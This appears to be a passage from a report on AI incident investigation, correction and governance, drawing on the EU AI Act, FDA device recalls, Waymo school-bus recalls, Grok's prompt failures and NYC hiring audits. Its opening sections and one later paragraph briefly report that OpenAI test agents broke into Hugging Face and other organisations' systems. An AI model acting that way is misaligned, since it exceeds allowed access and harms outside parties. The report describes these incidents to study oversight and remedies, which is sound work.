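*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on companies that place them on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model produced only about a tenth of the transcripts in the larger set the outside investigators received. If the Act doesn't cover internal models, the Commission would have least authority over the stage at which these incidents happened.

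### What EU authorities can demand

Since August, the AI Office has been able to demand documents about general-purpose models, obtain access to the models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) adds that officials may question staff and that employees can report suspected violations confidentially.

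Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains how the office's powers escalate. The office may begin with a structured dialogue with a provider about its tests and safeguards. It can fine a provider that then refuses access to its model. If the office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can order mitigation or, in the most extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

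On paper, the AI Office's powers give it much more access than METR and Redwood had, but it needs people who can interpret the evidence. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. They have to cover every major developer, while the inquiry into one week at OpenAI took three specialists and a great deal of computing.

National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems, including the lender's. If the lender is regulated, the authority will normally be its financial supervisor. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, the supervisor can demand the vendor's documentation and the data used to train and test the model. It can demand the source code only if other checks have proved insufficient and it needs the code to assess whether the system complies. EU product law also lets such authorities make unannounced inspections. Under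 Article 77, a public body that protects fundamental rights can demand documentation and, if that is not enough, ask the supervisor to arrange technical tests.

These powers suit the lender's case fairly well. The supervisor could compare the vendor's test data with the faulty income files and ask other lenders whether they had seen the same zeros. It is less clear whether the supervisor could demand records from the payroll-data supplier, which is neither the provider nor the deployer of the model. The supplier's record of its software change, the most important document, might therefore be the hardest to get.

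### A standing body or the company

Companies can investigate their own systems faster than outsiders can. OpenAI stopped the hacking tests within about a day of the alert on 19 July, and its engineers already knew how their systems worked. An outside official would have needed days just to learn what the records meant. Companies may also share more with researchers they have invited than with an agency that could expose their trade secrets. Cotra's point about unsettled methods applies to public investigators too.

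A company has little reason to ask the questions most likely to embarrass it. OpenAI decided which weeks the outside investigators could examine, and it excluded its own response and planned repairs from their inquiry. A company also sees mainly its own failures. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems during security tests in the same year, and a body with access to both companies could have looked for a common cause. METR compared four companies, but only because all four agreed to take part.

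The company should contain the harm and start investigating at once, but a standing public body should have the right to take over the worst cases. It should do so when an incident harms people outside the company or reveals a weakness that other developers may share. The Hugging Face intrusion would qualify on both grounds. The body would choose the investigation's period and questions, and it could hire specialists such as METR under its own authority. The company could argue for withholding a trade secret but would not make the final decision.

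A body that investigates AI failures should not also impose fines. The AI Office does both, so an engineer who answers its questions candidly may help build a case against their employer. The drawback of separating the two jobs is that regulators may have to gather some of the evidence again. The NTSB's rule is a reasonable compromise because it keeps the board's conclusions out of damages claims but leaves the facts available.

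A standing body would also need its own way to read the evidence. The NTSB has about 400 staff, but even that many people could not read the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's first scan flagged. The investigators would have to rely on AI tools, and they should avoid using a model from the company under investigation if they can. If they must use one, they should check a random sample of its conclusions by hand and have another developer's model examine the same records.

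## Correcting the failure and checking the correction

The lender now knows from the investigation that false zeros caused the extra refusals and that the payslip check never began. It has four tasks to do in response.

- Containment is already under way, because the lender has sent the model's refusals to a human reviewer since 17 May.
- Repair for those harmed puts right what has already happened. The 600 or so people wrongly caught by the fault before that date gain nothing from a better data feed.
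- Corrective action has to deal with both the zeros and the missing safeguards that let them through.
- Preventive action has to cover the lender's other data, since the credit bureau's file could also start recording missing values as zeros.

Containment stops the visible harm, so people can easily mistake it for a fix. It can also fail when an organisation lifts it too early. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July 2026 after making repairs, and its agents began breaking into Hugging Face four days later.

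### From problem statement to closure

Medical device makers use a formal cycle called corrective and preventive action (CAPA). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to prescribe its own version, but since February 2026 its rules have relied on ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality management. The work is much the same.

1. State the problem. The statement gives the requirement that the product failed to meet, and where, when and how often, without guessing at a cause. "The model is biased" would be a poor start. "Since 1 March, the file has shown zero income for about 1,000 wage earners a month" gives investigators something to explain.
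2. Decide how much work the risk justifies. A single misprinted letter does not need the full cycle.
3. Find the causes.
4. Choose the actions, and decide how to judge whether they worked.
5. Test the actions before using them, including for harm to safety or performance elsewhere.
6. Put them into practice, update the written procedures and train the staff.
7. After a period of ordinary use, check whether the failure has stopped.
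8. Close the file, or return to step 3.

The test in step 5, before release, can show that the new software handles a missing income correctly. Step 7 is still needed because only results from actual use can show that applicants are no longer being refused over a missing income. ISO 13485 requires a company to review whether its corrective action worked, but the company chooses what to measure and how long to wait.

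The cycle can turn into paperwork. In 2015, FDA inspections found more than 450 problems with companies' CAPA systems. Retraining the employee who made the mistake is a tempting but weak action. At the lender, the retrained analyst would still receive a report without figures for group B.

### Choosing a remedy

The main technical remedies differ in speed, scope and side effects. The speeds below are typical, but correcting a large or badly documented system can take much longer.

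| Remedy | Speed | What it reaches | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off | Minutes | All new harm from the system | Loses the benefits too; needs a manual process that still works |
| Human review | Hours to days | Only the cases people review | Delay and cost; reviewers may simply follow the score |
| Rollback | Minutes to hours, with a saved version | Faults that came with the update | Brings back old faults and may undo security repairs |
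| Filter | Hours to days | Bad inputs or outputs that a rule can recognise | Blocks some legitimate cases and misses variants |
| Threshold change | Minutes | Cases near the cut-off | Exchanges one kind of error for another |
| Data repair | Days to weeks | Faults in the inputs | Leaves past decisions as they were; may upset software tuned to the old data |
| Retraining | Days to months | Faults the model learned | Can change the result in any case |
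| Unlearning | Hours to weeks | The influence of chosen training records | Can weaken related abilities, and the material may return |
| Retirement | Weeks to months | The whole system, permanently | Users need a replacement, which brings its own risks |

A rollback was a suitable fix for GPT-4o's flattery because an OpenAI update had introduced the fault. It would not help the lender, whose model had not changed. Human review works, but the model refuses about 2,300 applicants a month while the fault persists. At 15 minutes per applicant, reviewing them takes 575 hours a month, which is the work of nearly four full-time employees.

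The lender could use a filter to block every application that lists zero income, but it would then turn away people who really have no wages and live on savings. Lowering the cut-off would restore the overall approval rate, but many of the extra loans would go to higher-risk applicants whose incomes had been recorded correctly.

Retraining could do more damage than either. If the vendor trained a new model on records containing false zeros, the model would learn that people with no income repay about as well as wage earners. After the supplier repaired its file, that model would start approving applicants who could not afford the loan.

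Unlearning means removing the influence of particular training records without training the whole model again. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The developer divides the data into S parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. Removing one record then requires retraining only one of the S models. If k records lie in random parts, the expected share of models to retrain is

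1 − (1 − 1/S)^k.

If the training data is split at random into 20 parts and a separate model is trained on each, deleting one record requires retraining 5% of the models, but deleting 50 requires retraining about 92% on average. The method therefore suits a few deletions better than a large faulty batch. Each model is also trained on less data, which can reduce accuracy.

Developers of large language models usually adjust the finished model instead of retraining it without the unwanted data, which may only hide what they meant to remove. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Jakub Łucki and colleagues trained a model further on ten unrelated examples and recovered most of the hazardous abilities that one such method had supposedly removed. If a company needs to be certain that a record has no influence, retraining without it is still safer.

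### When a fix breaks something else

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described the general difficulty as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A trained model combines its inputs, so changing how it treats income can also change the weight it gives to debt or age. Other software may depend on the old behaviour, as with the hospital monitor whose alarms relied on another vendor's risk scores.

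An average can conceal this. Let f be the share of cases that an update changes from wrong to right, and b the share it changes from right to wrong. The error rate becomes

e_new = e_old − f + b.

A fall in the error rate from 10% to 9% could mean that the update corrected 1% of cases and introduced no new errors, or that it corrected 5% and introduced errors in another 4%. In the second case, 200 of the lender's 5,000 monthly applicants would get a wrong decision from the updated model but would have got a correct one from the old model.

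Engineers therefore keep a regression test, a fixed set of cases that they rerun after every change, comparing each result with the earlier one. The lender's set should include real zeros, blank incomes, weekly pay, several employers and the file of the applicant who complained, with enough cases from each group. Some cases must never fail, and the team can set a limit on b for the others.

A regression test covers only the cases somebody thought to include. Even 300 random cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 1%. If engineers keep adjusting the system until it passes the same cases, a pass becomes weaker evidence, so someone else should withhold some of the cases from them.

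A corrected system may also need testing with the people who use it. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that an update that makes an AI more accurate can make people and the AI perform worse together, because users have learned when to trust the old version. A loan officer who has learned to ignore low scores for applicants with two employers may keep ignoring them after the vendor has fixed the problem.

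### Corrections under the AI Act

The European Union's *Art. 20 AI Act Corrective actions and duty of information* places the first duty on the provider. A provider that has reason to consider its high-risk system out of line with the Act must immediately do whichever of the following is appropriate:

- bring the system into conformity
- withdraw it, which stops further supply
- disable it
- recall it, which takes it back from deployers or out of service.

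The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers, importers and its authorised representative. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must immediately investigate the causes, together with the deployer that reported the problem, and inform the authorities.

A model that scores a missing income as zero arguably breaches Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors in their surroundings. The lender's vendor could still argue that its model conforms and that the data were wrong. If Article 20 applies, the vendor has to warn its other customers. The article doesn't require the payroll-data supplier to warn lenders that use a different vendor's model. It also requires nothing for the people already refused, who have to rely on other law or on the lender's own decision.

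Authorities can order corrections too. *Article 79* of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, although authorities will find few breaches to correct in high-risk systems until the postponed requirements take effect. The procedure is as follows.

1. An authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk evaluates whether it complies with the Act.
2. If it does not, the authority orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which may not exceed 15 working days, or less if other EU product law says so.
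3. The operator must correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU. If the problem extends beyond one country, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states.
4. If the operator does too little, the authority restricts, bans, withdraws or recalls the system provisionally.
5. If no other authority and not the Commission objects within three months, the measure counts as justified. For banned practices the period is 30 days.

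If somebody objects, the European Union's *Article 81 Union safeguard procedure* (2024) sends the matter to the Commission, which consults the authority and the operator. The Commission has six months from the original notification to decide, or 60 days for a banned practice. Under Article 82, an authority can also order measures against a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

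These time limits can be even shorter after a serious incident. Latham & Watkins notes that an authority must take measures within seven days of a report, and that these may include a recall or a sales ban. Seven days is soon enough to stop harm, but too soon to learn whether a repair works. An authority that closes its file after 15 working days will know only that the operator did something, unless it asks for the results of a later check.

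### Approving updates in advance

If every change to an approved product needs a new assessment, a company has a reason to leave a known fault alone. The FDA addresses this for medical devices with the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future updates when it applies for authorisation. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those updates without another application if it follows the plan.

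Congress put this arrangement into law in December 2022. The FDA's guidance on plans for AI, which it completed in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications, each specific enough to test
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing against fixed criteria, releasing the update and informing users
- an assessment of each modification's benefits and risks, alone and in combination with the others.

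For example, the plan for a tool that flags possible strokes on brain scans might allow retraining on images from new makes of scanner, if the tool still detects at least 90% of strokes and its detection rate doesn't fall by more than two percentage points for any group of patients. The manufacturer could not use the plan to release an update that missed either limit, or to turn the tool from one that alerts doctors into one that diagnoses patients by itself. Changing the plan generally requires another FDA review.

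The drawback of this speed is that the FDA does not examine each update before it reaches patients. It relies on the manufacturer's tests and records, which inspectors can examine afterwards. A plan also covers only the changes someone foresaw. Similarly, under the AI Act, a provider does not need a new conformity assessment for changes that the first one covered. The lender's vendor might have included yearly retraining in its first assessment, but probably not a new way of treating missing incomes.

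### The lender's remedy

By the end of May 2028 the fault has affected 3,000 applications, 1,200 from group A and 1,800 from group B. The lender must decide all of them again. The model refused about 2,000, and correct incomes would turn about 720 of those refusals into approvals. Reviewers should already have caught the 120 or so of these that came after 17 May. The remaining 1,000 applicants got a loan, but an incorrect income may have affected its size or price.

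The lender can, in a day, rerun the saved model using incomes from payslips, but working out what it owes each applicant takes longer. It should judge who was wrongly refused by their circumstances when they first applied, because the refusal may since have damaged their finances. Before paying out a new loan, it still has to check that the applicant can afford it now.

Some applicants will no longer want a loan. A person who borrowed €5,000 elsewhere for two years at 14% instead of 9% will pay about €280 more in interest, and the lender can base compensation on that difference. The lender should also ask the credit bureau to remove any trace of the first application that could lower the person's score.

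The rest of the plan addresses the causes. Suppose the investigators examined ten other entries in the risk register and found that six of the promised checks had never begun.

| Type | Action | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Mark missing incomes as missing, never as zero | Supplier, under an amended contract |
| Corrective | Hold any zero income until a payslip or the applicant confirms it | Data team |
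| Corrective | Count zeros daily and report drift monthly, separately for each group | Data team |
| Corrective | Give the feed an owner with a budget, a deputy and the power to suspend it | Risk committee |
| Corrective | Refuse release until the committee has seen the first result of every promised check | Risk committee |
| Preventive | Apply the missing-value check to the credit bureau's file | Data team |
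| Preventive | Start the six other missing checks | Their named owners |

The head of credit data already owned the feed on paper, but now also has the power to suspend it and the time to examine it.

### Setting the check before the repair

Almost any repair can look successful if the criteria for success aren't set in advance. The smaller lender described earlier would see its selection-rate ratio fall below 0.80 by chance in about one month in five. If it changed something after each such month, the ratio would be back above 0.80 the next month about four times in five, even if the change had no effect.

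The larger lender's risk function, which did not build the repair, therefore writes down its tests in May, before the new mapping starts on 1 June.

| Measure | Threshold | Sample and period |
|---|---|---|
| False zeros, found by comparing incomes with payslips | None | 200 random applicants from each group every month for three months |
| Gap between the groups' approval rates | Upper confidence limit below nine points | All 15,000 applications in the three months |
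| Time for an alert about planted false zeros to reach the owner | Same day | One unannounced test file a month |
| Time to decide when the supplier has no income figure | 95% within two working days in each group | All such applications |

If there are no false zeros among 600 applicants from a group, the 95% upper bound on the true rate of false zeros in that group is 3/600, or 0.5%. Before the repair, the rate was 10% in group A and 60% in group B. A single false zero reopens the investigation, because the new software should let none through.

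The committee accepted a gap of six points at release, and the fault widened it to fifteen. A gap of nine would mean that a third of the increase remained. Over three months, the standard error of the gap is about one point:

√(0.60 × 0.40/12,000 + 0.54 × 0.46/3,000) ≈ 0.010.

The one-sided 95% upper limit is 1.65 standard errors above the observed gap, so the repair passes if the observed gap is at most 7.3 points. The repair would pass about 90% of the time if the true gap is back to six points, and 5% of the time if it is still nine. With one month's data, the lender would fail a good repair almost half the time.

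The test files are needed to check that the alarm works, since it would stay silent both when no zeros arrive and when it is broken. The last measure is included to detect a possible side effect of the correction. The supplier has no income figure for 60% of group B, so an extra step for applicants without one could end the unequal refusals but delay group B more often than other applicants.

The lender must calculate the gap from the model's recommendations before human review, because the reviewers' corrections would hide a failed repair. It should also keep the check open until the supplier has installed at least one new software release, since installing a release caused the original failure. If all four measures pass and the lender has dealt with the 3,000 applications, the risk committee can end the human review and close the file.

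### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is a public example of a correction that did not fully resolve the problem. Its cars are designed to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After the release, the software in some cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing lights determined that they were blocking the bus, and they drove on. The obstruction rule predated the release but became dangerous only with the new prediction method, so the fault is itself an example of a change to one part of a system causing a failure in another.

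| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First event that Waymo later links to the fault |
| 17 October | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a fix in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already have the fix |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a school bus that is loading children in Austin, Texas |
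| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query into whether the fix was adequate |

NHTSA opened its first investigation because of a media report about one car in Atlanta. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA inferred that earlier incidents were likely, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

The Austin school district's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November, lists 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, including one in which a child was still in the road. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district took these five as proof that the updates did not work, but they are weaker evidence than that. Waymo did not finish installing the updates until 17 November, so some of the five cars may not have had them yet.

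The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The pause would have taken the cars off the road for about eight hours a day, but it would have been an ordinary containment measure if it lasted only until the fix was shown to work.

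The two sides also had different standards for success. The district wanted a guarantee that the cars would obey the law. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update made them better than human drivers near school buses. Human drivers set a low bar, since Austin's bus cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. But the counts of Waymo and human violations can't be fairly compared, because neither includes how many stopped buses the drivers met.

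The 12 January incident had a different immediate cause from the one Waymo had repaired. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car stopped correctly and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. These findings are preliminary, and the board has not yet determined a probable cause. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the board later added a 25 March incident to the same investigation.

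NHTSA's query covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix, and that the agency wants to establish what caused them. The query is not a finding that the fix failed. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

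"Most" is also hard to interpret without rates. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the query came almost a year after that. If there had been 20 incidents before the fix and 21 after, the weekly rate would have fallen by about 80%. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures. The available evidence suggests that the fix removed one cause of the failure but left at least one other, a wrong answer from a human.

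Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records similar trouble on freeways, including six events in April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, but on 18 May seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June.

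*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none involving collisions or injuries. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. In November Waymo recalled all 4,488 vehicles, and the recall's remedy is to keep them off freeways until the company has a better one. This contains the failure but doesn't correct it, so "interim remedy", the term Waymo used in another recall this year, would be more accurate.

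### Grok's two failures

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI announced the next day that someone had changed the bot's standing instructions without authorisation and had bypassed the company's review process. It promised to publish the instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

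Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok's replies praised Hitler and repeated antisemitic claims. On 12 July, xAI blamed an update to software that fed instructions to the bot. The update had brought back old instructions, including ones telling Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people, so it gave extremist answers to extremist posts. The faulty code was active for 16 hours. xAI removed it, reorganised the software and again promised to publish the instructions.

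An unauthorised edit caused the failure in May, but xAI did not describe the July update as unauthorised. A rule about who may change the instructions would not stop an approved change with bad contents. If xAI's accounts are right, the deeper cause in both cases was that a few lines of text could change what the bot told millions of people before any test had caught the effect. Those accounts are the only detailed evidence, and xAI has not published the records that outsiders would need to confirm them.

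The monitoring team xAI had promised should have limited the second failure whatever its cause, but the failure lasted 16 hours, which is a long time for a bot that answers in public. xAI could have tested this correction in June by giving a private copy of Grok a harmful instruction, without warning the team, and measuring how long the team took to switch it off.

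## Evidence on whether lifecycle governance reduces harm

xAI could have planted an instruction to test whether one team could catch one kind of failure. It is much harder to tell whether organisations that follow the whole governance sequence cause less harm than they otherwise would. No published study appears to make this comparison across many AI systems. Existing studies cover parts of the sequence, and many measure whether organisations did the work rather than what it achieved.

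### What would count as evidence

If governance works, organisations that adopt it should have fewer or milder incidents for the same amount of use, notice faults sooner and see fewer of them return. Researchers also need a comparison group, because results can improve for other reasons. Suppose lenders that adopted lifecycle governance used to refuse 5% of good payers and now refuse 3%, while the figure for other lenders fell from 5% to 4% because credit records improved. The estimated effect of governance is then one percentage point, not two:

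(3 − 5) − (4 − 5) = −1.

This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is doubtful when companies choose whether to adopt. Early adopters may already be careful, or may have just had an unusually bad year that was unlikely to be repeated.

Serious incidents are also too rare for small studies. If each company has one every ten years on average, and governance halves that rate, a one-year study would need about 450 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A study could use far fewer companies if it measured more frequent outcomes, such as data errors, or the number of days until staff notice a fault.

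Successful safeguards can also remove the evidence that they worked. In an example from Nirujan and colleagues, a hospital acts on a model's warning and prevents the illness that would have confirmed the warning.

### Why incident counts mislead

The number of recorded incidents depends on the amount of use U, the harm per use h, and the share of harms that somebody records, r:

recorded incidents = U × h × r.

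If use doubles and the share of harms recorded triples, the number of recorded harms triples even if harm per use halves. The share recorded can be very small. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects and found that a median of 94% went unreported. If reporting rose from 6% to 12%, the number of recorded side effects would double with no change in harm.

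Counts from inventories of AI systems are also hard to interpret. New York City's annual report in March 2026 listed a record number of algorithmic tools, according to City & State (2026), but city agencies report their own tools, so the increase could reflect more tools, fuller reporting or both.

Sampling cases directly avoids this difficulty. The lender's monthly payslip comparison, for example, would find false zeros at the same rate whether or not applicants complained. Where sampling is impossible, researchers at least need a measure of use, such as the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars encountered.

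### New York's hiring audits

The best-studied compulsory AI audit is the yearly bias audit of hiring tools required by New York City's Local Law 144. The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex and ethnicity, and the employer must publish a summary and notify applicants.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for employers' audits and notices in autumn 2023 as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 that had published an audit and 13 that had posted a notice. The sample consisted largely of employers that recruit Cornell University graduates, so the results are weak evidence about other parts of the job market.

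The low numbers do not show that employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides whether its own use is covered, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that fail to, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They conclude that nobody can tell from the public record whether the law has reduced discrimination.

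The published results are also probably better than those of the market as a whole. Only nine of the 386 ratios were below 0.8, but in a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on sale, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it does not require an employer with a bad result to fix the tool, but the employer takes a legal risk by publishing that result.

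Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected the 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. They warn that missing data on applicants' sex or ethnicity could hide a large gap. For example, suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and also selects 20 of 40 applicants who did not state their sex. In the worst case, those 20 are all men and the 20 rejected are all women, so the true ratio is 0.64, and the audit could not rule this out. Some employers and auditors also replaced old audits with new ones, which removed the record that a before-and-after study would need.

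In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reviewed the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department in charge had checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

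The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. However, it declined to study why it receives so few complaints, or to create a process for finding violations without them. As long as it does neither, its failure to find widespread non-compliance is weak evidence of compliance. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a research division, so it may be able to search for violations more thoroughly.

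### Recalls of medical devices

Medical devices offer evidence closer to actual harm, because the FDA publishes a list of authorised AI devices and a database of recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices with recalls up to November 2024 and found 182 recalls, involving 60 of the devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route.

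Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for manufacturer type, clearance period and medical specialty. This is consistent with pre-release testing preventing failures, but manufacturers that skip validation may also be careless in other ways.

A recall is also an ambiguous measure, since it requires both a fault and a decision to act on it. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. These companies may also sell more units, so that more users notice faults, or they may monitor their products better.

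A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices and modelled the time until a recall, adjusting for more than 30 other factors. The last column of the table gives the model's estimate for a typical radiology device with no safety reports.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Estimated risk of recall in the first year |
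|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% |

The recall rate was three times as high for devices without a clinical study, but most of that difference disappeared once the model included other factors. The ranges around the estimates also overlap almost completely, at 1.2% to 12.7% with a study and 1.6% to 16.8% without one. The model shrinks weak effects by design, so it may understate the benefit. Both papers used the FDA's list and largely cover the same devices, so they are not independent evidence. Clinical testing probably does reduce recalls, but neither paper establishes by how much.

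Corrections were often slow. At the end of the study by Lee and colleagues, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, including 20 that had begun more than three years earlier.

### Which stages get the attention

Research on responsible AI in machine-learning operations concentrates on the later stages of the lifecycle. Nirujan and colleagues mapped 44 studies to lifecycle stages and recorded deployment 34 times and data labelling once.

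Two studies suggest that many developers do not collect the data needed to evaluate governance. In 85 open-source projects that used software for fairness, privacy or explanation, developers mostly logged technical performance and rarely fairness or privacy measures. In a survey of 53,925 open-source repositories, tools for tracking experiments were much more common than tools for monitoring drift. Commercial lenders and hospitals may keep better records than open-source projects.

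Governance documents have a similar emphasis. The *MIT AI Governance Map* covers more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents as of 23 March 2026. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to judge which of six lifecycle stages each document covers. The documents mention risks most often at deployment and at operation and monitoring, rather than at data collection. The researchers call this a "post-hoc framing" and recommend more attention to risk when organisations collect and process data.

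A count of mentions does not show that rules come too late. Harm usually becomes visible once a system is in operation, so a law may sensibly require monitoring at that stage even if the cause lies in the data, as it did at the lender. The classification is also provisional. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from CSET, the Georgetown University centre that maintains the collection, reports that the pilot compared the models with human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative adds that most of the collection is US government proposals, and that the model tends to overstate how much documents cover.

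### Audits and inspections with a comparison

One of the few before-and-after studies of an AI audit concerns software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru named three companies whose products made many errors on darker-skinned women. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies.

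| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The public audit probably prompted the improvements, because the companies it named did better than Amazon and Kairos, which it did not name. However, nobody measured those two in 2017, and the named companies could have tuned their products to a test they knew about. Lower error rates also don't necessarily mean less harm to the people in the photographs.

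Better-designed studies exist outside AI. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues ran with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report readings just below the legal limit. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some readings rechecked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants polluted less. In New York the employer chooses and pays the auditor, so the experiment suggests assigning auditors and paying them from a central fund there too.

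David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson studied workplace inspections that California had assigned at random, in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). Injuries fell by 9.4% at 409 inspected workplaces compared with 409 similar ones. AI regulators that lack the staff to inspect every system could also choose systems at random, and would then learn, at little extra cost, whether inspections work. EU regulators still have time to measure a baseline, because the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027.

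### What aviation and medicines can show

Aviation has the most encouraging long-term record. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024) that the risk of death per passenger boarding fell from about one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Crashes are hard to hide and airlines count their passengers, so the fall is real. But engines, radar, pilot training, accident investigation and incident reporting all improved over the same period, and the figures don't separate their contributions.

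The comparison between aviation and AI is weakest at detection, because a pattern of wrong refusals is much easier to miss than a crash. Aircraft of one type also fly for decades, so what investigators learn from one crash can make many later flights safer, while a vendor may replace an AI model before investigators finish.

The history of medicines shows that reporting schemes catch some harms far better than others. Doctors could connect thalidomide with birth defects because the defects were rare and distinctive. The painkiller Vioxx, on sale from 1999 to 2004, raised the risk of heart attacks, which are so common that individual reports revealed little. Its manufacturer withdrew it after a controlled trial showed the increased risk. A wrong loan refusal likewise looks ordinary until someone compares groups, so incident reports alone, even in large numbers, are unlikely to uncover discrimination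 by a credit model.

### Paperwork in place of safety

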